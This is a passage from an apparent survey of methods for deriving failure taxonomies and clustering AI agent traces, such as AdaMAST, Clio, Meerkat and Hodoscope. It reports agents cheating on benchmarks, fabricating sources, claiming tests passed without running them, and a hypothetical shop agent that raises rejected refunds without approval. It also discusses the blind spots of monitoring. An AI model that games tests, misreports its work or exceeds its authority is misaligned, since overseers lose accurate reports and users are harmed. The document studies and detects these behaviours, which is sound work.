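*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* presents AdaMAST, which builds a new taxonomy for each system from its traces. It does this because a fixed list like MAST can't include failures that depend on a particular system's roles or subject matter, such as a physics solver's derivation that is numerically coherent but violates a physical law. Only the three headings, called axes, stay the same across systems, and they correspond to where a developer would make the repair.

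| Axis | Where the repair goes | Example of a code |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software around the agents | The agent breaks the required answer format |
| Role | One agent's job, or one phase of a single agent's work | When checking its work, the agent runs some of the tests and reports that everything passed |
| Domain | Knowledge of the subject | The solver overlooks edge cases in a proof |

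AdaMAST first has a language model describe the domain and identify the agents' roles, while ordinary software looks for signals such as loops, refusals and tool errors. The model then proposes codes for each axis in two passes. Further steps remove duplicates, check that each code is under the right axis, and look for gaps. Across 203 taxonomies, these steps reduced the median number of codes from 24 to 20.

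Four language models then test the draft by independently looking for errors in five held-out traces. An error stays if at least two models support it. The models assign each error to an axis, choose a code, and discuss disagreements for up to two rounds. AdaMAST accepts the taxonomy if the average κ between pairs of models reaches 0.75 and a separate coverage score reaches 0.70. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again with five new traces, up to five times.

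The κ of 0.75 measures agreement on broad areas of failure, not on individual codes, so the models can pass the test while disagreeing about which code fits. Merging two codes that the models confuse can also raise agreement, even when the distinction was real. The AdaMAST paper says that the test establishes that models can apply the taxonomy consistently but "does not certify that its codes are correct".

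The team checked correctness on TRAIL, a set of 117 GAIA runs that four software engineers had labelled with a hand-made list of 20 categories. AdaMAST produced 29 codes for these runs without using the engineers' labels. A panel of four models then labelled the runs twice, once with each list. The panel's agreement with the engineers' labels (κ) was 0.682 with AdaMAST's codes and 0.516 with the hand-made list.

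This result is surprising because the engineers had used the hand-made list themselves, which should have favoured it. But the figures cover agreement on only three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system), and they count a label if any one of the four models gave it. When the team required two models to agree, κ for AdaMAST's codes fell to 0.500, and with three it fell to 0.307. Asking the models to point to evidence and discuss their answers raised the two-model figure to 0.725. For the 20 specific categories, κ was only about 0.34.

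The TRAIL result is therefore evidence that AdaMAST's codes help a panel of models find the same broad areas of failure as human experts, and that they do so better than one hand-made list. It is much weaker evidence that any particular code is right. AdaMAST's codes have also improved agents' performance in several experiments, and they overlap little from one domain to another.

### Five models and three experts

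*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) studied agents that search the web and write long reports. The team used versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Qwen as open coders, hoping that differences between models from five developers would produce a wider range of codes. A language model first wrote a failure report on each run, and the coders read this report alongside the record of the run.

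Different models divided the same material into very different numbers of codes. For runs from one group of three agents, Grok and Claude each produced 17 codes, Qwen 19, Gemini 125 and DeepSeek 197. The team used embeddings to find similar codes, had a language model merge them where appropriate, and dropped codes that came up too rarely, which left 51. Dropping rare codes keeps the list manageable, but it could remove the only record of an unusual and serious event.

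In the next stage, three experts independently labelled 24 runs with a draft set of categories, then 54 in each of two further rounds. After every round they spent about five hours settling disagreements and revising the definitions. They ended up with 14 failure modes, grouped under reasoning, retrieval and generation. The most common, with 19 per cent of the failures, is "strategic content fabrication", in which an agent invents data, methods or sources that make its report look rigorous.

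The team then coded 36 runs from two agents that it had not used to build the taxonomy. It found no new categories and concluded that the taxonomy had reached saturation. But even if the runs were independent, a type of failure missing from the taxonomy could still occur in up to 8 per cent of runs, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### Mistakes that models share

In one of the failure reports that the OPPO team published, Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently mistook events after its training data ended for fabrications. It was analysing what an agent had written about plugins for the note-taking program Obsidian. It listed two dates in July 2025 as invented "future events", although they had passed by the time the paper appeared in December. It also treated a feature called Bases as fictitious, but Obsidian introduced Bases in 2025. Other models with similar cut-off dates could make the same mistake,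 and their agreement would then wrongly seem to confirm Gemini's analysis.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge true and false statements. If the models accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the proportion of false statements that both accept is

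*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Making each model more accurate would reduce shared errors more than pairing models from different families. Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false statements. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4 per cent. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of about 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families when they read the models' judgements from their internal activity. The measured rate of shared error was 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent for different-family pairs. With another way of reading the activity, the rate was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4.

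Larger panels have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models were equivalent to only about 2.18 independent judges, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. This figure is the number of judges, *k*, divided by 1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.391. All nine models were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. If AdaMAST's four annotators were equally correlated, they would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

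More capable models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, and that accurate models' errors were more strongly correlated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. These studies concern questions and statements rather than long traces, so their exact figures may not apply to traces.

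The teams have partial answers. Lu and colleagues say their comparisons show that no single model dominates the categories, but concede that this doesn't rule out biases that leading models share. They recommend treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review. The AdaMAST team points out that when one model's vote was enough, its mixed panel agreed better with the TRAIL experts than four copies of GPT-5.4 did (0.682 against 0.625). The team acknowledges that the four copies did better when two votes were needed (0.630 against 0.500).

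Errors that language models share are less of a problem for finding failure categories than for confirming them. During open coding, a failure gets into the data if one of five models detects it, so even a slightly different model may add failures the others miss. In an agreement test, each model that makes the same mistake makes the wrong answer look better supported. A mixed group of models is therefore a sensible choice for open coding, but people should still check a sample of what the models agree on, including runs in which none of them found a failure.

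### Ideas that come before the traces

Grounded theorists argued about how much an analyst should know in advance, and a language model has already read a great deal about how agents fail. AdaMAST uses this knowledge to propose common system and domain failures before it examines individual traces for evidence, then keeps only those that the traces support. It derives role codes entirely from the traces. In response to the concern that the model's prior knowledge could bias the codes, AdaMAST stresses that no person writes the starting ideas and that every surviving code needs evidence.

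The evidence requirement guards against listing failures that never happened, but it does less to stop the starting ideas from shaping the list. A trace with thousands of lines will usually contain something that fits a general code like "stagnation", and a model looking for that code may not check whether another description would fit better. To follow Charmaz's approach, the team would have to publish the starting ideas beside the final codes, so that readers can see how many of the codes were new.

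That comparison is possible for one category in the OPPO taxonomy. The team gave its coders three example categories based on earlier papers, including the one that introduced MAST. One example, "failure to understand requirements", came through open coding, merging and three rounds of expert revision with the same name and the same definition, except that "system" replaced "agent". The category may well be a good one, but it came from the examples rather than the traces. It accounts for 10.55 per cent of the failures.

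AutoTraceGT starts without a list of categories, but its instructions contain example codes that could influence what it finds. One of Lu and colleagues' examples is "persists without adjusting strategy", and the core category the pipeline later found for GAIA is "persistent repetition without adaptation". They tested the influence of the instructions on ALFWorld by rewording them and changing the examples. The codebooks stayed about as similar as when only the order of the runs changed. This is reassuring, but the team used the same similarity measure, which barely changes when a codebook has a few extra categories.

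A more direct test would be to plant an unfamiliar failure in some of the traces. For example, in a few of the shop's runs, the agent could change a customer's delivery address while processing a refund. If the pipeline created a category for this without any hint in its instructions, that would be much better evidence that it can find unfamiliar failures on its own.

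## Clustering thousands of runs to find patterns nobody specified

AutoTraceGT's stopping rule leaves most runs in a large dataset unread. Clustering can cover every run, because a program converts each piece of the logs into numbers once and then groups the pieces whose numbers are similar. Nobody has to name a failure in advance. But the program only groups similar text, so a person still has to work out what the pieces in each group have in common and whether it matters.

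### From logs to named clusters

Most clustering systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the runs into units. A unit can be a whole run or a single step, such as one tool call.
2. Have a language model summarise each unit in a sentence or two. Step 6 of the refund run might become "repeats a rejected payment with a larger amount".
3. Convert each summary into an embedding.
4. Group embeddings that lie close together into clusters.
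5. Have a language model read a sample from each cluster and write a title for it.
6. Have a person read samples from the clusters that look interesting, going back to the original logs.

The usual method for step 4 is k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the program places *k* centres among the points. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two operations until the assignments stop changing. Every point ends up in a cluster, even if it resembles no other point.

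Density-based methods, such as HDBSCAN, group points that are crowded together and leave isolated points out. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters. Suppose three of the shop agent's steps are unlike all the others. K-means will usually add them to a large cluster nearby, though it may give them a centre of their own. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of five will probably discard them as noise.

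Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) introduced this summarise-and-cluster approach for AI assistant logs in *Clio* and applied it to a million conversations with Claude. They credit others with similar systems for general text. Clio also groups its clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a few dozen broad headings and work down to thousands of narrow ones. The researchers estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for the summaries. This assumes about 1,000 tokens per conversation, and agent traces are often far longer.

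On 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. People who checked its output on real conversations judged 96 per cent of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3 per cent of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong there. Recognising that a conversation is about tax law is easier, though, than noticing that an agent skipped a check. The summaries were also most likely to leave something out when a conversation was long and covered several topics. Many agent runs are like this, which is a good reason to cluster an agent's steps instead of its whole runs.

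Clusters can reveal patterns that no single log shows. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

### What the user has to supply

With Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, the user starts with a question written as a rubric, such as "potential issues with the environment the agent is operating in". Transluce's *Search and Clustering* explains that a language model checks the runs against the rubric and Docent clusters the matches. The user can start with a rubric as loose as "cases of cheating" and tighten it after seeing some results. Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to work and now directs users to a plug-in that lets their own coding agent plan the analysis.

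To find failure modes with the newer version, the user has to define which ones count as "actionable" and "prevalent". According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a judge then names the main failure modes in each transcript, and the agent groups them and splits the groups until each is specific enough to act on. This is useful to a developer with a long list of bugs. But asking for prevalent failures steers the search away from one-off failures, such as an agent deleting one customer's records.

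Meerkat, which Stein, Brown and colleagues describe in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, requires a rule instead of a question. The user states in plain language what must not happen, and the program looks for sets of runs that break the rule together. Suppose the shop's agent refunds Mrs Okafor on Monday and again on Thursday. Each run looks correct, and the double payment appears only when someone reads both. Meerkat first arranges the runs by hierarchical clustering, which nests small clusters inside larger ones. It then gives the rule, the runs and the clusters to an AI agent to choose which clusters to open and which runs to compare. The agent returns a verdict on the whole collection, a score for each run, and the sets of runs it flags as breaking the rule.

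In their hardest tests, Stein and colleagues hid six related requests among about 600 harmless ones. Each of the six looked innocent alone, but together they helped someone prepare an attack. A monitor that judged one conversation at a time was nearly useless on the biology cases. Meerkat, using the model Qwen3.5, reached an average precision of 0.142, where 1 means that all six topped the ranking and a random order would score about 0.01. At that precision, a reviewer would still have to read many harmless conversations. Results also varied between attempts. On one difficult case with GPT-5.4, only one attempt in ten ranked the conversations better than chance at the lowest reasoning effort, compared with five in ten at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens.

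Meerkat did well on real benchmark runs. On CyBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, it found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4 per cent), about four times the rate in earlier audits. Stein and colleagues confirmed the incidents by hand. An analyst who read only failed runs would have missed all 16. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at the command line, Meerkat found that the software around the top-ranked agent had supplied it with some of the answers. When Stein and colleagues replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the top-ranked agent's score fell from 81.8 to 71.7 per cent, which would have put it in 14th place.

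*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that the security company Rival built to handle millions of steps. For the simplest version, the user needs only the logs. The system embeds the text of each step directly, without summarizing it first, so no language model has to read every step. K-means then groups the steps, and a model names each cluster from a small sample near its centre.

In the fuller version, a coding agent builds a tree of clusters and treats each k-means result as a proposal. It reads steps from the middle and the edge of every cluster. It splits a cluster if the steps at the edge show a different activity, and merges two clusters if they look like the same activity. It names the clusters only after settling their membership, so that it can compare all the names.

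Dar reports five problems that users found in their own agents' logs this way, mostly with the simple version. One cluster contained steps in which the agent had investigated things outside the target the user had set. The runs had completed their tasks, so the success rate didn't reveal this. Another problem was that a tool mishandled valid search patterns, so many searches returned nothing. Dar doesn't report how many clusters people read without finding anything, so it is unclear how often clustering exposes problems that a success rate hides.

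### Comparing one group of runs with another

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, start from the observation that misbehaviour often varies between models and between tests. For example, one model may cheat on a test while others don't. Users must supply at least two groups of runs, and the tool highlights what one group does more often than the rest. It doesn't classify behaviour as right or wrong.

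Hodoscope splits each run into actions, which are single tool calls. A language model summarises each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. Its instructions are to leave out the names of files, libraries and functions, and to mention any failure. Reading part of a file should therefore get nearly the same summary in one project as in another. Hodoscope then embeds the summaries and uses t-SNE to arrange them on a flat map, where similar actions are close together.

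It then estimates how crowded the map is for each group separately. It places a small bell-shaped hill on every action and adds up the hills, scaling the result so that large and small groups have the same total volume. For a group of interest, numbered 1 out of *m* groups, the density difference at a point *p* is

Δ(*p*) = *f*₁(*p*) − [*f*₂(*p*) + … + *f*ₘ(*p*)] / (*m* − 1)

Here *f*₁ is the density of the group of interest, and the second term is the average density of the other groups. The program colours the map red where Δ is positive and blue where it is negative. A reviewer clicks on points in the red areas to read the original actions.

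To see why this helps with an uncommon behaviour, suppose the shop tests two agents, A and B, on the same refund requests and records 4,000 actions from each. Agent A enlarges a refund after a rejection in 80 actions (2 per cent), and agent B does so in four (0.1 per cent). The numbers below are invented. Density is the percentage of an agent's actions per unit of area on the map.

| Action | Agent A | Agent B | Area on the map | Density, A | Density, B | Δ for A |
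|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up an order | 1,600 | 1,640 | 20 | 2.00 | 2.05 | −0.05 |
| Requests an ordinary refund | 720 | 756 | 9 | 2.00 | 2.10 | −0.10 |
| Enlarges a rejected refund | 80 | 4 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.10 | +1.90 |
| Emails a customer | 800 | 790 | 10 | 2.00 | 1.98 | +0.02 |
| Reports to the owner | 800 | 810 | 10 | 2.00 | 2.02 | −0.02 |

Agent A's own map is equally dense everywhere, so the enlarged refunds don't stand out. If the analyst pools all 8,000 actions, k-means will probably put the 84 enlarged refunds (about 1 per cent of the total) in the same cluster as the 1,476 ordinary refund requests. If a model names this cluster from ten random members, there is a 57 per cent chance that the sample includes no enlarged refunds. Even if it includes one, the model will probably call the cluster "requests refunds". Comparing the agents cluster by cluster wouldn't help much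 either, since the refund cluster contains 20 per cent of A's actions and 19 per cent of B's. But the enlarged refunds have by far the largest difference in the density comparison.

This comparison counts actions, not runs. The 80 enlarged refunds could come from 80 runs or from one run in which the agent tried 80 times, so the reviewer has to check which before concluding that the agent does this habitually.

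Hodoscope can also put a group's actions in order for review. The first action on the list is the one with the largest density difference. After that, the program repeatedly picks the action with the highest score, where

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already picked

The weight rises with the density difference, from nearly zero to 1, and is 0.1 where the difference is zero. In the shop's data, an enlarged refund has a weight of about 1, so one that lies 0.2 units from another already on the list scores 0.2 (1 × 0.2). An email has a weight of only about 0.11, but at a distance of 3 units it scores 0.33 (0.11 × 3) and comes next. The reviewer therefore sees the most distinctive behaviour first and doesn't have to read 80 copies of it before seeing anything else.

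### Three tests of Hodoscope

Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on three sets of runs with more than 63,000 actions in total. In Commit0, where agents rewrite code removed from a software library, they compared 940 actions by the model MiniMax-M2.5 with 17,563 by 14 other models. In ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass the tasks only by cheating, they compared 26,375 actions by GPT-5 on these tasks with 6,966 on the original, solvable versions. In SWE-bench, where agents fix software bugs, they compared 4,006 actions by the model iQuest-Coder-V1 with 7,853 by four others.

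Researchers had already documented the cheating in the last two sets, so these sets could be used to test whether the tool would find it again. The ImpossibleBench test is less independent, because Zhong and Raghunathan co-wrote the paper that introduced that benchmark. In the SWE-bench runs, the cluster that revealed the cheating contained only 79 of iQuest's 4,006 actions, or 2 per cent. In each of the three cases, the researchers using the tool needed less than ten minutes and read at most 12 actions.

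To measure how much effort this saved, they wrote strict rules that identify unmistakable cases of cheating. The rules matched 17.3 per cent of MiniMax's actions, 1.1 per cent of actions on the impossible tasks and 3.3 per cent of iQuest's actions. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, to find the first such case.

| How the program orders the actions | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
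|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No density weighting at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN fitted to the other groups | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method cuts the amount of reading by a factor of about 6 on Commit0, 10 on SWE-bench and 23 on ImpossibleBench, compared with reading in random order. Cheaper models did about as well. Analyzing nearly 12,000 SWE-bench actions with the default models cost about $35.

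Most of the evidence for comparing groups comes from ImpossibleBench. In the other two sets, the program found the cheating almost as quickly from the crowding within the suspect group alone, probably because the cheating actions were nearly identical and sat close together on the map. In the shop example, by contrast, the enlarged refunds are spread as thinly as everything else. Even a 2 per cent behaviour can therefore stand out without a comparison if the agent does it the same way every time. On ImpossibleBench, where agents cheated in several ways, the result without a comparison also varied widely, averaging 62 with a standard deviation of 72.

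The saving would be smaller in ordinary use, because each list covered only the group that contained the cheating. A reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 Commit0 models to suspect might have to start 15 lists. The reviewer also has to recognise the misbehaviour. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the SWE-bench actions without any background, the model called it "a routine investigation step". A person less familiar with benchmark cheating than the researchers could easily make the same mistake.

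The Commit0 result was new. Hodoscope showed a cluster of actions that was far more common for MiniMax-M2.5 than for the other models. Researchers who read some of these actions found that a flaw in the test's setup let agents copy the original code instead of writing their own. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, confirmed the flaw on behalf of OpenHands, which publishes the scores, and reported new results after the fix.

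| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

These scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test with 16 tasks. On that count, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three after the repair and took almost four times as long, so it almost certainly had relied on the flaw. The other four models each lost two tasks. Any one of those losses could be ordinary variation between attempts, and DeepSeek's model became faster after the repair. The scores alone are weak evidence about how much these four had copied.

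### How clusters go wrong

Clusters can form around topics instead of behaviour, because embeddings reflect everything in a text, including its subject. The shop's steps might fall into clusters about lamps, rugs and chairs, each with both careful and careless refunds. An analyst can spot this when the members of a cluster share nouns but not verbs.

In Dar's test data, four agents had checked 2,737 warnings from a program that looks for security flaws, taking 87,140 steps in total. When Dar sorted the steps with text patterns, the categories described what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. Embedding clusters of the same steps mostly described what the code was about. These topics showed that all four agents judged certain kinds of warning correctly only about a quarter of the time, but not what the agents had done wrong.

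Hodoscope's summaries are meant to prevent this, and the table of results suggests that they do. Without the summaries, a reviewer of the SWE-bench runs would read 31 actions instead of three. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a further correction by subtracting the average embedding from each embedding. Their texts all describe agent failures, so the embeddings point partly in the same direction. Subtracting the average leaves the differences between failures.

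But removing details can also hide important differences between runs. If the summary of the £310 payment is "issues a refund after an error", clustering can no longer separate it from a £4 mistake.

Analysts rarely know the right clustering settings in advance, and the best ones can vary widely between datasets. Zhong and colleagues gave HDBSCAN an unfair advantage by using the known answers to choose the best minimum cluster size for each dataset. The best values were 128 for Commit0, 256 for ImpossibleBench and 2 for SWE-bench. Even with this tuning, HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope on all three.

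K-means draws partly arbitrary boundaries, even when the clusters look sensible. Tamkin and colleagues found that kinds of conversation blend into one another rather than forming separate groups. The analyst can test for this by clustering again with different starting points and a different *k*. If a cluster has 40 members the first time and 300 the next, its size is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is.

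*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) gives an example with 98 outputs from an agent that decides on access requests. K-means put 58 outputs in one cluster, 37 in another, and the remaining three in clusters of their own. The paper treated those three as negligible. That may have been right in this example, but a rare failure, such as admitting an intruder once, would also produce a single unusual output.

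In larger collections, a rare event more often disappears into a big cluster. Possible signs are a vague cluster title and members at the edge that have little to do with those in the middle, so Taxi's coding agent reads samples from the edge. Clio's standard version also deletes small clusters to protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on that protection, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of the cut-off. Anthropic disables the cut-off for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues still say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Hodoscope can also miss rare behaviours, because a behaviour from one run may be too small to see on the map.

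Taxi assigns each new step to the nearest existing cluster until somebody publishes a new tree. This keeps the counts comparable from month to month, but it can hide new behaviour. Suppose the shop gives its agent a new tool for exchanging goods. Taxi will probably assign the first exchanges to the refund cluster, so the owner would see more refunds and no sign of a new behaviour. Dar warns that an old taxonomy can "force a stale lens on new data". One way to check whether the old clusters still fit is to measure how far new steps lie from their cluster's centre, because that distance should grow when they no longer do.

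A map of density differences does not show behaviour common to every group. If agents A and B both enlarged refunds in 2 per cent of their actions, the difference there would be close to zero. Shared failures are common in practice. All four agents in Dar's data misjudged the same 574 security warnings, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce about 120 such cases. Nearly half of the 574 came from one software project whose answer key may be wrong, but without that project the count was still 309 against an expected 65.

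An analyst can get around this by choosing groups that differ in another way. The shop could compare runs in which the payment tool rejected a request with runs in which it didn't, or runs from before and after a change to the tool. To choose each comparison, the analyst needs some idea of what might make a difference, so the search still relies on some assumptions.

### Turning a cluster into a code

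Unlike a code in a codebook, a cluster has no definition or decision rule that an annotator can use to judge a new step. A step belongs to a k-means cluster because it lies closer to that cluster's centre than to any other. If the analyst adds another centre nearby, the step may change clusters even though the step itself is the same. A model writes the cluster's title afterwards, as a guess at what some of the members have in common, so the title doesn't determine membership either. Two annotators can't measure their agreement on a cluster until somebody has written a definition of it.

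Taxi lets the user mix several ways of assigning steps to categories. Embeddings assign steps by closeness, for a small one-time cost. Text patterns assign them by wording and cost almost nothing, but leave some steps without a category. Taxi can also give a written definition to a decision model, which picks from a list of options without writing any text. This option costs more than embeddings but less than an ordinary language model, and Dar still calls it experimental. A sensible order is to discover a category with embeddings, then apply it with a written definition.

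ProbeAgent adds a test between these two stages. Huang and colleagues have a language model explain each failure, group failures with similar causes, and describe the error in each group. The model then checks the description against every member of the group and against the 15 most similar failures outside it. They accept the description only if it fits every member and none of the outside failures. Otherwise the group stays unresolved. One accepted description covers eight failures in which an agent transferred a customer to a human and then skipped the required closing steps.

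The 1,244 failures yielded 536 descriptions, about one for every 2.3 failures, which means that many descriptions must rest on very few examples. Human annotators accepted 90.0 per cent of the descriptions that the system had assigned to failures, and correctly rejected 83.3 per cent of similar but wrong ones. They therefore accepted about one in six of the wrong descriptions, which suggests that it is harder to tell neighbouring descriptions apart than to recognise one that fits. The members of a group must also be more similar to each other than to anything outside it. This requirement raised agreement with a reference model's labels from 78.0 to 91.8 per cent. However, the same model writes and checks the descriptions, so it could repeat its own misunderstanding.

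In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set aside 20,000 of 252,557 sessions from agents in everyday use to discover undesirable behaviours. A cheap model listed the behaviours, and a stronger model grouped equivalent ones. People then chose groups that recurred and that a program could locate in the logs. The resulting catalogue has 28 families, such as claiming that tests passed without having run them. Each family has a program that searches for possible cases and a written criterion that a cheap model uses to confirm them. Two annotators independently checked 100 examples that the system had built, and both confirmed the behaviour in 84. The catalogue resembles a codebook much more than a set of clusters does, but it omits behaviours that occurred only once or that a program couldn't find in the logs.

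The shop's analyst could do the same on a small scale with the enlarged refunds. The definition might be "after the payment tool rejects a request, the agent asks for a larger amount that the owner has not approved". The decision rule could include cases where the larger payment also fails and exclude cases where the owner agreed to the new amount. A program could then find every payment that followed a rejected one in both agents' logs, and two people could apply the rule to the results. Some of the 84 actions in the original spot on the map would probably not fit, and the search might find others that the embeddings had placed elsewhere.

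## Testing the categories on other systems and in repairs

The rule for enlarged refunds came from one shop's logs, and a hotel's booking agent might never break it. To test how well such categories apply to other systems, researchers map one taxonomy onto another or use it on a different kind of agent, then look for failures that fit no category. They also use the categories to repair agents, choose between runs and predict failures, and check whether the results improve.

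### Building a crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that maps each category of one taxonomy to its nearest counterparts in another. The analyst compares definitions and examples, because two teams may use the same name for different things. For each category, the analyst records whether the other taxonomy has an equivalent, a broader or narrower category, a partial overlap, or no match. The analyst then repeats the mapping starting from the other taxonomy, which can give very different results.

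*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* maps the 29 codes that AdaMAST produced for the TRAIL runs to TRAIL's 20 hand-made categories and reports a clean counterpart for 28 of the codes. But 22 of those 28 map to just five categories, so the 28 cover at most 11 categories, and at least nine have no matching code. Some matches also look loose. For example, a code for a tracking component with wrongly configured tags maps to "incorrect problem identification". A language model asked for the closest category will usually name one, so the instructions should allow "none" as an answer.

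A category without a counterpart may be a real discovery, but it may also have a more ordinary explanation. The other team may have left out that kind of failure on purpose, as Cemri and colleagues did with invented facts. Its agents may have been unable to fail that way, since an agent working alone can't ignore another agent. Or the other list may have a broader heading that the analyst considered too vague to count. To tell which explanation is right, the analyst has to read how the other team picked its runs and what it meant by a failure.

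*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* compares its own 65 types of failure with MAST's 14 modes. It draws on 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 described in GitHub reports. In its mapping, 67 per cent of the failures from papers and 63 per cent of those from GitHub belong to types without a MAST counterpart. Every MAST mode matches at least one of the 65 types, though MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

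Much of the gap probably comes from a difference in scope. The GitHub episodes are mostly about tools, infrastructure and the interfaces through which programs call one another. For example, the shop's agent might send a correct refund request that the payment company rejects because it has changed its interface. The longer list has a type for this failure, but MAST doesn't, because Cemri and colleagues were looking for faults in the design of multi-agent systems.

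The study also checked 50 random episodes directly against MAST. It found no counterpart for 39 (78 per cent), compared with 33 (66 per cent) under the mapping of types. The two methods agreed on 36 episodes. These totals imply that 29 episodes had no counterpart under either method and 7 had one under both, while 10 had one only under the mapping and 4 only under the direct check.

| | Direct check: a MAST mode fits | Direct check: none fits | Total |
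|---|---|---|---|
| **Type has a MAST counterpart** | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| **Type has none** | 4 | 29 | 33 |
| **Total** | 11 | 39 | 50 |

κ between the two methods is only about 0.32. The difference between 66 and 78 per cent could easily be chance, since it rests on ten disagreements in one direction and four in the other. The top row is more worrying. Where the mapping promised a counterpart, the direct check found a suitable MAST mode in only 7 of 17 episodes.

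This can happen because a type contains varied episodes. A type for agents that ignore error messages might map to MAST's step repetition mode, since many such agents retry the same step. An agent that ignored the error and moved on would belong to the type but not to step repetition. A coverage figure from a crosswalk is therefore a rough estimate, and coding a sample of episodes directly with both lists would give a better one.

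### What changes with the setting

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted MAST to single agents that operate websites and desktop programs through the screen. Their published mapping between the two sets of categories shows how much a list made for teams of agents has to change to fit agents that work alone.

| MAST mode | In the list for computer-use agents |
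|---|---|
| Disobey task specification | Kept |
| Disobey role specification | Removed |
| Step repetition | Split into planning loops, where the agent can't find another approach, and actions with no effect, where it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that nothing changed |
| Conversation reset, loss of history, withholding, ignored input | Merged into losing track of earlier steps |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | Split into choosing the wrong place on the screen and misusing a tool |
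| Premature termination, unaware of termination conditions | Merged into premature termination |
| Incomplete and incorrect verification | Merged, except where the screen visibly stayed the same |

The team then diagnosed 122 genuine failures from five benchmarks. Actions with no effect accounted for 36 of them and planning loops for 20. Both groups, nearly half the failures, would have fallen under MAST's single mode for repetition. In one run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Only six failures fell outside the adapted list, and another eight were too ambiguous to place.

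But the finer distinctions are harder to apply. Two language models agreed fairly well on whether a recorded failure was genuine (κ = 0.71) but much less on what had gone wrong (κ = 0.41).

Some of the mergers are questionable too. Premature termination now includes agents that are unaware of their termination conditions, although they carry on too long rather than stop too early. The crosswalk omits MAST's modes for task derailment and failing to ask for clarification, although an agent working alone can drift from its task or fail to question the user. The new list also has a category for plans that rely on features a program doesn't have, but the crosswalk gives no MAST source for it.

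Agents that work for different people require a larger change. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own files, credentials and instructions that the others could not see. Some agents shared a goal, while others were buyers and sellers with opposing interests. Open coding produced 20 failure modes in four groups: finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and staying within the rules and the client's instructions.

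MAST counts withholding information as a failure because its agents are supposed to work together. When agents represent different parties, sharing information can also be a failure, as when a buyer's agent tells the seller the highest price its client will pay. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore define each failure relative to the person or organisation that the agent represents.

Separate workspaces also mean that an annotator needs to see more than the final document. In one run, an agent preparing an antitrust document wrote that an expert's report had not been provided, but another agent had the report and the first had never contacted it. A reader couldn't tell from the document alone whether this was a mistake or a lie. Other failures still fit MAST's categories. No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, which MAST would count as missing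 verification.

### One general list or many local ones

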